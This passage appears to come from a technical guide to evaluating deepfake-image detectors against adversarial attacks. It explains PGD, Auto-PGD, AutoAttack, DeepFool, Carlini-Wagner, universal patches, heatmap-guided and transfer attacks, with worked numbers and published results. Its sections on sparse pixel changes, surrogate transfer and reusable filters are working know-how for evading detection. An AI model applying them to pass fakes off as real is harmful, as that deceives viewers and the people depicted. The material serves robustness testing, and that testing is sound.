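The algorithm above optimises the margin directly. Most published attacks instead optimise a loss, usually cross-entropy, which developers also use to train classifiers. For a fake, cross-entropy is −ln p, with p now calculated from the margin, and an untargeted attacker maximises it.

With two classes, the choice of loss matters less than the literature suggests. The gradient of each common loss is the margin's gradient multiplied by some number, and PGD discards the size of that number, so in exact arithmetic all these losses would produce the same steps. With ten classes, the steps would differ because each loss weighs the competing classes differently. Rankings of losses on ten-class benchmarks are therefore a poor guide for two-class detectors.

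Computers do not use exact arithmetic, though, so a very small multiplier can round to zero. The table shows the multiplier's size for a fake the detector is unsure about and for one it is very confident about.

| What the attack does | Size at a margin of 1.2 | Size at a margin of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the cross-entropy for "fake", −ln p | 0.23 | 0.000000002 (rounds to 0) |
| Lowers the cross-entropy for "real", −ln(1 − p) | 0.77 | 1.00 |
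| Raises the probability margin, (1 − p) − p | 0.36 | 0.000000004 (rounds to 0) |
| Lowers the raw margin | 1 | 1 |

In the usual 32-bit format, p rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17.3. The first loss then has a gradient of zero at every pixel, so the attack leaves the image unchanged and the detector appears impossible to fool. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some systems use to save time, this happens once the margin exceeds only about 8.3.

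*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient was zero at nearly every pixel value. A strong attack on the cross-entropy lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, whereas a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the network's logits by a constant, which changes none of its labels, made the cross-entropy attack far more effective.

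Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse a more systematic version of that repair, which divides the logits by the gap between the two largest and treats the gap as a constant when calculating the gradient. For a two-class detector with a margin of 20, this raises the multiplier from 0.000000002 to about 0.013. Using the raw margin avoids the problem without rescaling.

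The probability margin in the third row comes from *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). It outperformed the other losses they tried against leading robust networks with ten or more classes. With two classes it becomes 1 − 2p, which barely changes with the logit when p is near 0 or 1, so it would fail on a confident detector just as cross-entropy does.

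An assessor can detect the problem by counting how many entries of the gradient are exactly zero at the starting image. If most are zero with the cross-entropy loss but not with the margin loss, the cross-entropy loss is causing the problem. If most are zero with both, the detector may be masking its gradients, and changing the loss will not help.

### Step size, iterations and restarts

The two-pixel detector also shows what a badly chosen step size does. Each row below starts from the unaltered fake, with ε = 0.1.

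| Step size | Steps | Lowest margin reached | Margin at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.07 | 20 | −0.006 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 20 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

With steps of 0.10, the first pixel alternates between 0.4 and 0.5 and never lands near 0.45, so more iterations would not help. With steps of 0.07, the label flips at the third step, flips back at the fourth and keeps alternating. An attack that returns its last image would report a failure after 20 steps, even though nine of its earlier images flipped the label. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench*, a comparison of 102 attack implementations, that many programs return the last image.

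If an attack's steps are too small, it ends before it can use the full pixel budget. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a detector of phishing links with budgets up to 0.3, using ten PGD steps of 0.01. Those steps add up to 0.1, a third of the largest budget. Averaged over the budgets, the detector's accuracy was 72.5% under PGD but 61.0% under FGSM, which uses the whole budget in one step. They traced this result to the step size. When a single-step attack beats a many-step attack, it is a clear sign that the many-step attack is badly configured.

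With a random start, a pixel value may have to move from one edge of its allowed range to the other, a distance of 2ε. The number of steps times the step size should therefore be well above 2ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps of 0.25ε, a total of 5ε, on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and the loss levelled off before the last step.

If the average margin is still falling at the last step, the attack needs more iterations. A curve that has leveled off is weaker evidence that the attack has run for enough iterations. Croce and Hein ran a form of PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven different step sizes, and it tended to level off short of the loss that a better method reached. The shape of the curve is also a poor guide to the detector's robustness. Durgule found similar average loss curves in networks with substantially different robust accuracy,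 and the number of steps before the label flipped separated the networks more clearly.

Restarts help when the margin has several peaks or valleys within the budget. On the two-pixel detector, a photograph with the values (0.46, 0.25) has a margin of −0.309. With ε = 0.1, raising both pixels as far as possible gives a margin of 0.011 and flips the label to "fake". But if a random start puts the first pixel below 0.45, small steps that increase the margin lower that pixel to 0.36, where the best margin is −0.029, too low to flip the label. A random start falls below 0.45 45% of the time, but five independent starts all do so only 1.8% of the time. A run from the unaltered photograph also finds the flip here, so it is worth including.

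Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better than PGD. A single start can still miss some failures, even when the losses are similar. In their digit results, going from one start to 20 lowered robust accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. When an image's best margin is close to zero, a small difference in loss decides the label. An assessor can plot the success rate against the number of restarts and stop when new restarts flip almost no more images.

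### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user chooses only the number of iterations. The step size starts at 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole budget. At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD either halves the step size or keeps it. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the method searches widely for a long period before making finer adjustments.

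The program halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the objective, which suggests that the steps are overshooting the best values. It also halves the step size if the size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best result hasn't improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the best image so far. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the early steps.

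Without that last feature, steps of 0.2 on the two-pixel fake make the first pixel bounce between 0.4 and 0.6. Halving the step size to 0.1 leaves it bouncing between 0.4 and 0.5. After another halving to 0.05, one more step from the best image reaches (0.45, 0.40) and flips the label, so the user did not need to know the right step size.

Auto-PGD's gain over well-tuned PGD is modest. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. When the attacks optimized the raw margin, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 37 networks, but its average robust accuracy was only slightly lower, at 49.5% compared with 50.4% for the PGD version that most often did best. Switching Auto-PGD's loss to cross-entropy made a larger difference, raising average robust accuracy to 54.0%.

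In *AttackBench*, a broader comparison, Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close its curve of accuracy against budget came to the best curve that all the attacks together could produce, with 100% meaning equally good. For l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, two forms of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. The basic iterative method, essentially PGD without the random start, scored 94.6%, and FGSM scored 62.9%.

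The same attack can also perform very differently from one software library to another. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, one library's Auto-PGD scored 97% and the original program scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two used different default losses. Assessors therefore need to report the library, its version and the loss along with the attack's name.

### AutoAttack and what it loses with two classes

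No single attack works best on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four in a package called AutoAttack:

- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy** runs once for 100 iterations.
- **Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR)**, a loss described below, aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, and an image counts as flipped if that change fits the budget.
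- **Square Attack** changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's scores, so useless gradients cannot stop it.

An image counts as correctly labelled only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein used the package on 49 published networks whose developers had tried to make them robust. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The exception scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its developers had tested it with 180 restarts.

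Some results show why combining attacks is useful. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the DLR attack. On another, FAB flipped no labels, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. The DLR attack was the most dependable of the four. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same network, while cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind.

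Unfortunately, DLR is the one that a two-class detector rules out. For an image with the correct class y, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Dividing the loss by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits keeps it unchanged when the logits are rescaled, so its gradient doesn't vanish just because the network is confident. However, a two-class detector has no third logit. Using the second-largest instead would make the numerator and denominator equal for every correctly labelled image, so the loss would always be −1 and its gradient zero. The version that targets a chosen class also needs a fourth logit.

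Mamede and colleagues therefore ran AutoAttack on their deepfake detectors without the DLR attack. This left Auto-PGD with only the cross-entropy loss, which is risky if the detectors are very confident. They also ran an attack that targets the margin directly, which partly compensates. A simpler replacement is to run Auto-PGD on the raw margin. Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle defeat a margin loss too, but only if it made the margin's own gradient round to zero.

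### Newer alternatives

AutoAttack is still the usual test for image classifiers in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust networks. Researchers have recently criticised its fixed budget, the computation it requires and its fixed definition of a wrong answer.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticize AutoAttack for testing one budget at a time, because networks' rankings can change with the budget. All ten ImageNet networks they compared moved at least two places in the l-infinity ranking when the budget changed from its standard value. They also object that AutoAttack does not let users trade accuracy for speed. Their alternative combines several attacks that look for the smallest successful change, and lets the user choose a total of 4,000, 8,000 or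 12,000 passes through the network per image.

At the largest setting, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 networks not used to design it, but the differences for l-infinity attacks were small. On a scale like the one in *AttackBench*, AutoAttack scored at least 98.2% on all 13 networks and the new combination at least 99.1%. The stronger argument for the new combination is that it gives results for every budget. The specification already partly addresses this by testing five budgets.

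Xie and colleagues point out that AutoAttack often takes longer than training the network, and propose a single PGD-style attack whose step size falls smoothly from 2ε towards zero. This let them test networks on a million images, and the results differed significantly from those on the usual smaller test set. For a detector, the time saved could be used to test more generators and more photographs, although the attack would need a different loss.

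The most serious failure comes from how an attack defines success. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that adds a hidden "dummy" class beside each real one. Ordinary attacks push an image from its true class into the matching dummy class, which the defence then converts back to the correct label. AutoAttack put the robust accuracy of one such network at 58.61%, but an attack that lowered the scores of the true class and its dummy together reduced it to 29.52%.

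Detectors can have the same structure even when their designers don't intend to mislead anyone. Suppose a detector has separate logits for "generated", "edited" and "real", and displays "fake" if either of the first two is the largest. An attack that lowers only the "generated" logit may change the top class from "generated" to "edited", in which case the user still sees "fake". The attack should instead lower the difference given by the larger fake logit minus the "real" logit, because the displayed label changes exactly when that difference crosses zero.

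### Settings for the example detector

Auto-PGD on the raw margin, logit + 0.80, is a suitable main attack for the invented detector in the specification. A reasonable initial setting is 100 iterations from the unaltered image and from each of four random starts. For the 920 correctly labelled fakes, this takes at most 460,000 gradient calculations per budget. FGSM needs only 920 more and serves as a check, because it should never flip an image that the main attack cannot. Square Attack can cover cases where the gradients are useless.

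The assessor can save time by starting with the smallest budget. An altered image that flips the label at 1/255 is also within every larger budget, so only images whose labels haven't flipped need another attack. Counting each success towards the larger budgets also prevents the success rate from falling as the budget grows, which happened when a single step overshot on the two-pixel detector. Saving an altered image rounds its pixel values, which keeps it within any budget that is a whole multiple of 1/255 but can undo a flip that only just succeeded.

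## Finding the smallest, sparsest or most reusable change

An attack with a fixed budget shows only whether it flipped each image's label. With a budget of 8/255, a fake that needs a change of 0.5/255 and one that needs 7.5/255 both count as flipped, although the detector is much more robust on the second. A minimum-norm attack distinguishes them by searching for the smallest change that flips each label. The size of that change estimates the image's distance from the decision boundary, where the margin is zero.

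A single search for the smallest change that flips each image gives the attack's success rate at every budget. If 300 of 920 fakes flip within 2/255 and 700 flip within 4/255, the success rates at those budgets are 33% and 76%. Plotting the success rate against the budget gives a security evaluation curve. The median distance is a useful summary because, unlike the mean, it can be calculated even if the search fails on some images, as long as it succeeds on more than half.

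The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest change that flips the label. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.2, a better attack may succeed with a smaller one, so a weak attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) contrasts attacks with proofs that no smaller change exists, which are much harder to obtain.

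### Three distances for the same fake

Suppose a linear detector has two pixels and the margin

m = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.9

and a fake has the values (0.9, 0.3). Its margin is 2.7 + 1.2 − 2.9 = 1. The smallest change that brings the margin to zero depends on how the attacker measures size.

| What the attacker minimises | Change | l2 size | l-infinity size | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 size | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.200 | 0.160 | 2 |
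| l-infinity size | (−0.143, −0.143) | 0.202 | 0.143 | 2 |
| Number of pixels | (0, −0.25) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1 |

For the l2 size, the shortest change runs along the weight vector, whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance is 1/5. For the l-infinity size, both pixels move equally and each unit of movement lowers the margin by 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 1/7. An attacker limited to one pixel chooses the one with the larger weight, because it only has to move by 1/4, while the other would have to move by 1/3.

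For any linear detector, the size of the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is the margin divided by the gradient's l2 norm, its l1 norm or its largest absolute entry, depending on the norm used to measure the change. A distance therefore means little unless the assessor names the norm. All three changes in the table stop exactly on the boundary, where the detector still labels the image "fake", so a real attack has to change the image slightly more.

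### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends the linear calculation to networks by repeating it. For a detector with two labels, the attack works as follows.

1. Calculate the margin m and its gradient g at the current image.
2. Treat the detector as linear and take the shortest step to its boundary, which is −m × g / ‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the l2 norm of the gradient.
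3. Repeat from the new image until the label changes or the margin is practically zero.
4. Multiply the total change by 1.02 to carry the image across the boundary.

On the linear detector, a single step gives the change (−0.12, −0.16). The curved detector from the PGD example, with the margin 10(x₁ − 0.45)² + 2x₂ − 0.81, needs more than one step. Starting from the fake at (0.5, 0.5), the first step lowers the margin from 0.215 to 0.018 and the second lowers it to 0.000004. Because this margin curves upwards, every step stops just short of zero. The extra 2% takes the margin to −0.004 and flips the label.

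The total change has an l2 size of 0.107, while the smallest change that reaches the boundary has a size of 0.101. DeepFool never revises its early steps, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss the true minimum.

The DeepFool paper compared its method with FGSM and with Szegedy and colleagues' older search for small l2 changes. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average change was 0.19% of the image's l2 size with DeepFool and 4.7% with FGSM. That comparison favours DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for the l-infinity norm and was given one budget for all images. Szegedy's method is a fairer comparison. On a CIFAR-10 network, it found changes of 2.4%, against 2.3% for DeepFool, but it took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took 1.1 seconds.

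For l-infinity distances, the step becomes −m × sign(g) divided by the gradient's l1 norm, which gives a step of size 1/7 on the linear detector. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists one limitation of DeepFool, that it cannot target a chosen wrong class, but this doesn't matter when there are only two labels.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack puts the size of the change and the need to flip the label into one objective. For a fake and a two-class detector, the attacker minimises

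‖δ‖² + c × max(m(x + δ) + κ, 0)

The first term is the squared l2 size of the change. The second is a penalty that is zero once the margin falls to −κ, so κ sets how far past the boundary the image must go. For a photograph, the attacker replaces m with −m.

The constant c sets how much the penalty counts. If it is too small, the attacker does best by accepting the penalty and leaving the label alone. On the linear detector with κ = 0.01, moving a distance t in the best direction gives an objective of t² + c × max(1.01 − 5t, 0). For small c the minimum lies at t = 2.5c, short of the boundary. The attacker doesn't know in advance which c is large enough, so a binary search halves the range of candidates each time. Starting with a range of 0 to 0.2, it runs like this:

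| c | Distance moved | Margin | Label | Next range for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.202 | −0.010 | real | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.375 | fake | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| 0.075 | 0.188 | 0.063 | fake | 0.075 to 0.1 |
| 0.0875 | 0.202 | −0.010 | real | 0.075 to 0.0875 |

The search converges on 0.0808, the smallest c that works. Every larger value gives the same change in this example, but on a real network a large c can make the optimiser produce a larger change than is needed to flip the label, so the attacker keeps the smallest successful change found during the search.

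Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the attack writes each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any number w. A standard optimiser can then adjust w freely without clipping the pixel values.

The penalty uses logits instead of probabilities, and *Feature Squeezing* (2017) attributes the attack's success against defensive distillation to this choice. That defence trains a network on another network's softened outputs. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried, so the low rate reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks.

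A failed search still proves nothing about the detector. The software described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) stops searching when c passes an upper limit. When a search fails, an assessor should record the image as "no flip found".

The binary search also takes a lot of computation. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) used 1,000 gradient steps for each value of c in its version of the attack. At that rate, trying ten values on each of the 920 fakes in the example specification would take 9.2 million steps, compared with at most 460,000 for Auto-PGD at one budget.

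*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) removes c. Its attack, DDN, uses the gradient to choose a direction and then rescales the whole change to a set length. The next length is a little shorter if the resulting image flips the label, and a little longer if it doesn't.

If the length starts at 0.25 and changes by 5% at each step, the lengths on the linear detector are 0.238, 0.226, 0.214 and 0.204, all of which flip the label. The next, 0.193, is too short to flip it, so the length rises to 0.203. Rony and colleagues report l2 sizes comparable to those of the best existing attack with as few as 100 steps per image, or 92,000 for the 920 fakes. FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, needs no penalty constant either. *AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, compares many such methods.

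### Five attacks on a fake-image detector

Carlini and Farid tested five attacks on detectors of generated images. Their main target was a ResNet-50 network that its developers had trained on 720,000 images, half of them from the image generator ProGAN. It also recognised images from ten other generators. Its AUROC was 0.97, and stayed above 0.94 after JPEG compression and blurring. A concurrent study, *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors* (2020), tried FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack.

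Deliberate changes affected the detector far more. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, an l2 change of 0.02 cut the share of fakes it caught to 50%, and a change of 0.1 cut that share to 0.1%. Random guessing at this false positive rate would catch only 5% of fakes, so 50% is better than chance, although Carlini and Farid call it chance performance.

An ImageNet classifier with the same architecture needed changes over 16 times larger to fall to chance. To find out why the detector was so sensitive, Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations from 2,000 attacked fakes. The average showed a regular grid aligned with the 8 by 8 pixel blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected but did not confirm that the training data contained a JPEG artifact. If so, the detector had partly learned to recognise a difference in how the files were processed.

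The smallest l2 changes disappeared when Carlini and Farid saved the images as PNG files with 8 bits per colour value, because any change of less than half a step of 1/255 rounds back to the original value. An l2 change of 0.02, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each of their images, moves each value by about 0.013 of a step. Concentrated on fewer values, it could move only 26 of them by a full step each. An assessor can use the unrounded distance to compare detectors, but it underestimates the change someone uploading a file would need to make.

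**Sparse changes.** One attack changes as few pixels as possible and moves each value by at most one step, which amounts to flipping the lowest bit of the stored number. It first runs the l2 attack with that limit. It then restores the pixels that changed least, locks them, and runs again on the rest, repeating until it can't reduce the number of altered pixels further. The detector still mislabeled the altered images after they were saved as PNG or even JPEG files, but this result doesn't cover heavier compression.

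| Pixels changed | Fakes labelled "real" |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 50% |
| 2% | 71.3% |
| 4% | 89.7% |
| under 11% | nearly all |

Changing about 500 of an image's 50,176 pixels by one step was enough to flip half the fakes. Flipping half the photographs to "fake" took about 3,500 pixels, or just under 7%. Carlini and Farid found this difference surprising. The size of the difference depends partly on the threshold, because a lower threshold would make photographs easier to flip and fakes harder to flip.

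They also attacked a detector that names the suspected generator, and counted an attack as successful only if the detector labelled the image "real". Flipping the lowest bit of half the pixels cut the detection rate on ProGAN images from 99% to 0%.

Most of their other results on the main detector are AUROCs.

| Attack | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit of 40% of pixels | 0.966 | 0.27 |
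| One visible patch, reused on every fake | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| One change to the generator's input | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Lowest-bit changes built on a surrogate | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The attack on the generator's input creates a new image instead of altering a finished one, so a pixel budget cannot describe it. Only someone who controls the generator can use this attack. The generator StyleGAN makes each face from two lists of numbers, one for broad features such as pose and one for fine detail such as freckles. Carlini and Farid searched for a single fine-detail list that would make the detector classify the face as real, whatever the broad-feature list contained. The faces remained photorealistic.

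For the surrogate attack, Carlini and Farid trained their own smaller detector on ProGAN images. It was much less accurate than the target detector, with an AUROC of 0.85, yet images built to fool it also fooled the target, which they never had to query. They considered this the most realistic of their attacks.

The main detector dates from 2020, and the generators ProGAN and StyleGAN from 2017 and 2018, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current products. But Demchenko and colleagues' attacks on reconstruction-based detectors show that the weakness has persisted.

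### One change for many images

An attacker who has to fool a detector thousands of times may prefer a change that needs no new computation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every image. To fit one for fakes, the attacker minimises the total margin over a set of training images,

m(x₁ + δ) + m(x₂ + δ) + … + m(xₙ + δ)

with the same δ in every term and the usual limit on its size.

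On a linear detector, a shared pattern works as well as one made for each image, because the gradient is the same for every image. With the 150,528-input detector described earlier, one pattern that changes each value by three steps flips every fake with a margin below 1.77, provided no values are already at the end of their range. A real detector's gradient varies between images, so a shared pattern is a compromise. If it works well, the detector has the same weakness on many images.

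Carlini and Farid's universal patch is a visible square of 24 by 24 pixels, about 1% of the image, which they pasted over each fake. They fitted it on 5,000 images, and it lowered the AUROC to 0.085 on other images. A person would see the square, so the result matters most for screening without human review. An assessor testing a universal change likewise needs to fit it on images separate from the test set. Otherwise, the success rate may only show that the change works on the images used to fit it.

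*2D-Malafide* (Galdi, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) reuses a filter across images instead of a pattern. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, and the attack learns the weights. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights and an 81 by 81 filter has 6,561, compared with 150,528 separate changes for an ordinary perturbation of a 224 by 224 colour image. The weights stay fixed, but their effect differs from image to image because it depends on the pixels being filtered.

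They fitted a separate filter for each of five ways of manipulating faces, using 1,399 images, and tested the filters on 599 others. They measured the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate when its threshold is set so that it misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real images. A detector that guessed at random would score 50%. The table gives the range across the five manipulations for filters fitted against a detector called CADDM, and shows how well those filters worked on another detector, SBI.

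| Filter | Equal error rate of CADDM | Equal error rate of SBI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–2.5% | 0.7–7.1% |
| 3 by 3 | 2.8–4.8% | 5.3–9.7% |
| 9 by 9 | 3.2–8.7% | 4.7–9.0% |
| 27 by 27 | 46.4–51.9% | 6.0–8.0% |
| 81 by 81 | 47.1–64.0% | 2.2–10.3% |

The large filters ruined CADDM's ability to separate fakes from real faces but hardly transferred. On one manipulation, the 81 by 81 filter even lowered SBI's error rate, from 7.1% to 2.2%. Filters fitted against SBI never raised CADDM's error rate above about 5%.

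Galdi and colleagues also report that small filters produced unnatural colours and large ones left faces distorted or unrecognisable. A fake of a politician is of little use if nobody can recognise the politician, so these results aren't comparable with success rates at 8/255. They show, however, that CADDM can accept images that no longer resemble natural faces. Calculating the equal error rate also resets the threshold for the attacked images, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half the labels would flip at an operator's fixed threshold.

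### Choosing regions with a heatmap

A heatmap can also help an attacker limit a change by showing where to make it. In *Explainability-driven adversarial robustness assessment for generalized deepfake detectors*, Cirillo, Gervasio and Amerini (2025) use explanation methods to find the regions that most influenced a prediction. They then run gradient-based attacks on the most relevant regions and on irrelevant ones, and measure the drop in accuracy and the attack success rate. An attacker can confine PGD to a chosen region by setting every step to zero outside it.

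Amerini, Barni and colleagues, in *Deepfake Detection, Attribution, and Authentication*, a 2026 overview of an Italian research project, give the average results.

| Images | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 99.7% | 50.1% |
| DALL-E 3 | 51.2% | 73.7% |
| Midjourney | 50.0% | 75.6% |

The higher success rates on newer generators are less informative than the ProGAN figure because accuracy on those generators was close to 50%, which is what guessing achieves when fakes and real images are equally common. The clean check in the example specification would have stopped the test at that point. The averages also don't separate relevant from irrelevant regions, so they don't show whether attacking the relevant regions flipped more labels.

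In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) compared five explanation methods by attacking the parts of fake faces that each method's heatmap ranked highest. They divided each face into about 50 segments, attacked only the top one, two or three, and measured the drop in detection. On one type of face swap, the detector caught 97.8% of fakes before any attack. After attacks on three segments, it caught 24.5% if the explanation method LIME had chosen the segments and 68.6% if RISE had.

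Location clearly matters, since the attack and the number of segments were the same. But Tsigos and colleagues did not attack random or low-ranked segments, so their results cannot show how much better it is to choose segments with a heatmap than without one.

In *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models*, Gowrisankar and Thing (2023) perturb the segments because deleting them, though simpler, gives misleading results on faces. They note that a face with a blank patch is unlike anything in the training data, so a change in the score may come from the missing evidence or from the strange input.

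Gowrisankar and Thing instead make a heatmap for the real image from which the fake was made, then attack the same region of the fake. Tsigos and colleagues compared this approach with using the fake's own heatmap, on 150 fakes of each of four types. With LIME, the fake's own heatmap led to more flips on all four types. Across all five explanation methods, though, the real image's heatmap led to more flips in 14 of 20 comparisons. The regions that a heatmap marks as the reason for a "fake" label are therefore not reliably the best ones to attack.

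The linear detector with weights (3, 4) shows one reason. Its fake has pixel values (0.9, 0.3). Blacking out the first pixel lowers the margin by 2.7 and blacking out the second lowers it by 1.2, so a heatmap made this way would mark the first as more relevant. Yet changing the second pixel by just over 0.25 flips the label, while the first would have to change by more than 0.33. The heatmap measures how much each pixel currently contributes to the margin, but the size of the change an attacker needs depends on how fast the margin changes with the pixel.

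A heatmap-guided attack helps an assessor find where the detector is fragile. If changes to the background flip as many labels as changes to a manipulated face, the detector may be relying on something other than the manipulation. To support that conclusion, the assessor needs a control that runs the same attack, with the same budget, on randomly chosen regions of equal area. The assessor can report the success rates for relevant, irrelevant and random regions side by side.

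## Attacking a detector whose internals are hidden

Most people who want to fool a detector can't calculate its gradient, because they don't have its parameters. They can build the attack on a surrogate, a different detector that they fully control, and hope that the altered image also fools the target. If the target labels images they upload, they can instead search for a successful change by trial and error. The example specification includes a test of each method, one in which the attacker has only a surrogate and one in which the attacker can get at most 1,000 labels per image from the target.

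### Why a borrowed gradient can work

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box method such as PGD on the surrogate and submits the resulting image to the target. The attack works if lowering the surrogate's margin also lowers the target's, which depends on how closely their gradients align.

The linear detector with 150,528 inputs shows how much agreement the attacker needs. Suppose the surrogate's weights are also +0.001 or −0.001, but their signs match the target's on only a share q of the inputs. An FGSM step on the surrogate moves the matching values in the right direction for the target and the others in the wrong direction. The target's logit therefore falls by

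150.528 × ε × (2q − 1)

The gradient signs of two unrelated detectors would match on about half of the input values, so the changes would cancel. With perfect agreement, a budget of 8/255 would lower the logit by 4.72. Flipping the label of a fake with a margin of 1.2 takes 25.4% of that drop, so the surrogate has to match 62.7% of the signs. It would have to match 75.4% at 4/255 and 56.4% at 16/255. This is one reason transfer studies often use larger budgets than white-box studies.

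### Making the attack less specific to the surrogate

An attack on one surrogate exploits everything that lowers that surrogate's margin, including quirks that no other detector shares. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over several surrogates, several steps or several altered copies of the image. Averaging tends to cancel the quirks and leave the part of the gradient that other detectors share.

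Averaging the surrogates' gradients works like a vote. If each linear surrogate matches the target's signs on 60% of the inputs and their mistakes are independent, the sign of the average gradient is the majority sign.

| Surrogates | Signs that match the target | Target's margin at 8/255 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.26 | fake |
| 3 | 64.8% | −0.20 | real |
| 7 | 71.0% | −0.79 | real |

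If all the surrogates make the same mistakes, averaging them works no better than using any one of them, so a varied set helps more than a large set of similar ones.

Attackers often average the surrogates' cross-entropy losses, but the attack may then do little to fool the most confident surrogates. If a fake has a margin of 1.2 on one surrogate and 20 on another, nearly all of the average gradient comes from the first, which is easier to fool. *MS-GAGA* (Ho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving more weight to surrogates that are confident or hard to fool.

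Momentum averages over steps. Where PGD uses only the current gradient, a momentum attack keeps a running total,

new total = μ × old total + current gradient,

and moves each pixel value according to the sign of the total. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is 3, −2, 3 and −2 over four steps. PGD moves the value back and forth and ends where it began. With μ = 1, the totals are 3, 1, 4 and 2, so the value moves the same way each time. A direction that persists along the whole path is more likely to reflect something other detectors also respond to than one that depends on the surrogate's exact shape at one point.

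An attacker using random input transformations averages the gradient at each step over slightly resized, padded, shifted or rotated copies of the image. Changes that work only at one exact pixel position contribute little to the average. For shifts alone, the attacker can blur a single gradient instead, which takes less computation and gives roughly the same result as averaging over shifted copies. Blurring may work less well against detectors that rely on very fine pixel patterns, since it also weakens the fine detail in the attack.

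Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, tested momentum with UnivFD as the only surrogate and a budget of 8/255. They also proposed an attack that extends momentum by targeting the network's intermediate features, the patterns it extracts before reaching a decision. They reasoned that different detectors share more of these features than of their final layers. The table gives each detector's average accuracy.

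| Detector | No attack | PGD | Momentum | Momentum and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD (the surrogate) | 80.2% | 38.6% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| RINE | 86.1% | 42.2% | 38.6% | 37.7% |
| DRCT | 76.7% | 41.1% | 51.7% | 37.6% |
| Cozz | 67.7% | 52.0% | 50.6% | 50.5% |
| Rajan | 59.9% | 55.6% | 55.1% | 54.7% |
| Corvi | 59.2% | 53.4% | 51.4% | 49.5% |

Momentum beat PGD on four of the five targets, but by less than four points each time, and it did much worse on DRCT. The settings may have favoured momentum, because ten steps of 0.8/255 add up to exactly the perturbation budget. Under PGD, a pixel value that changes direction even once cannot reach the limit. The Rajan and Corvi detectors were right on fewer than 60% of images before any attack, so their results are weak evidence.

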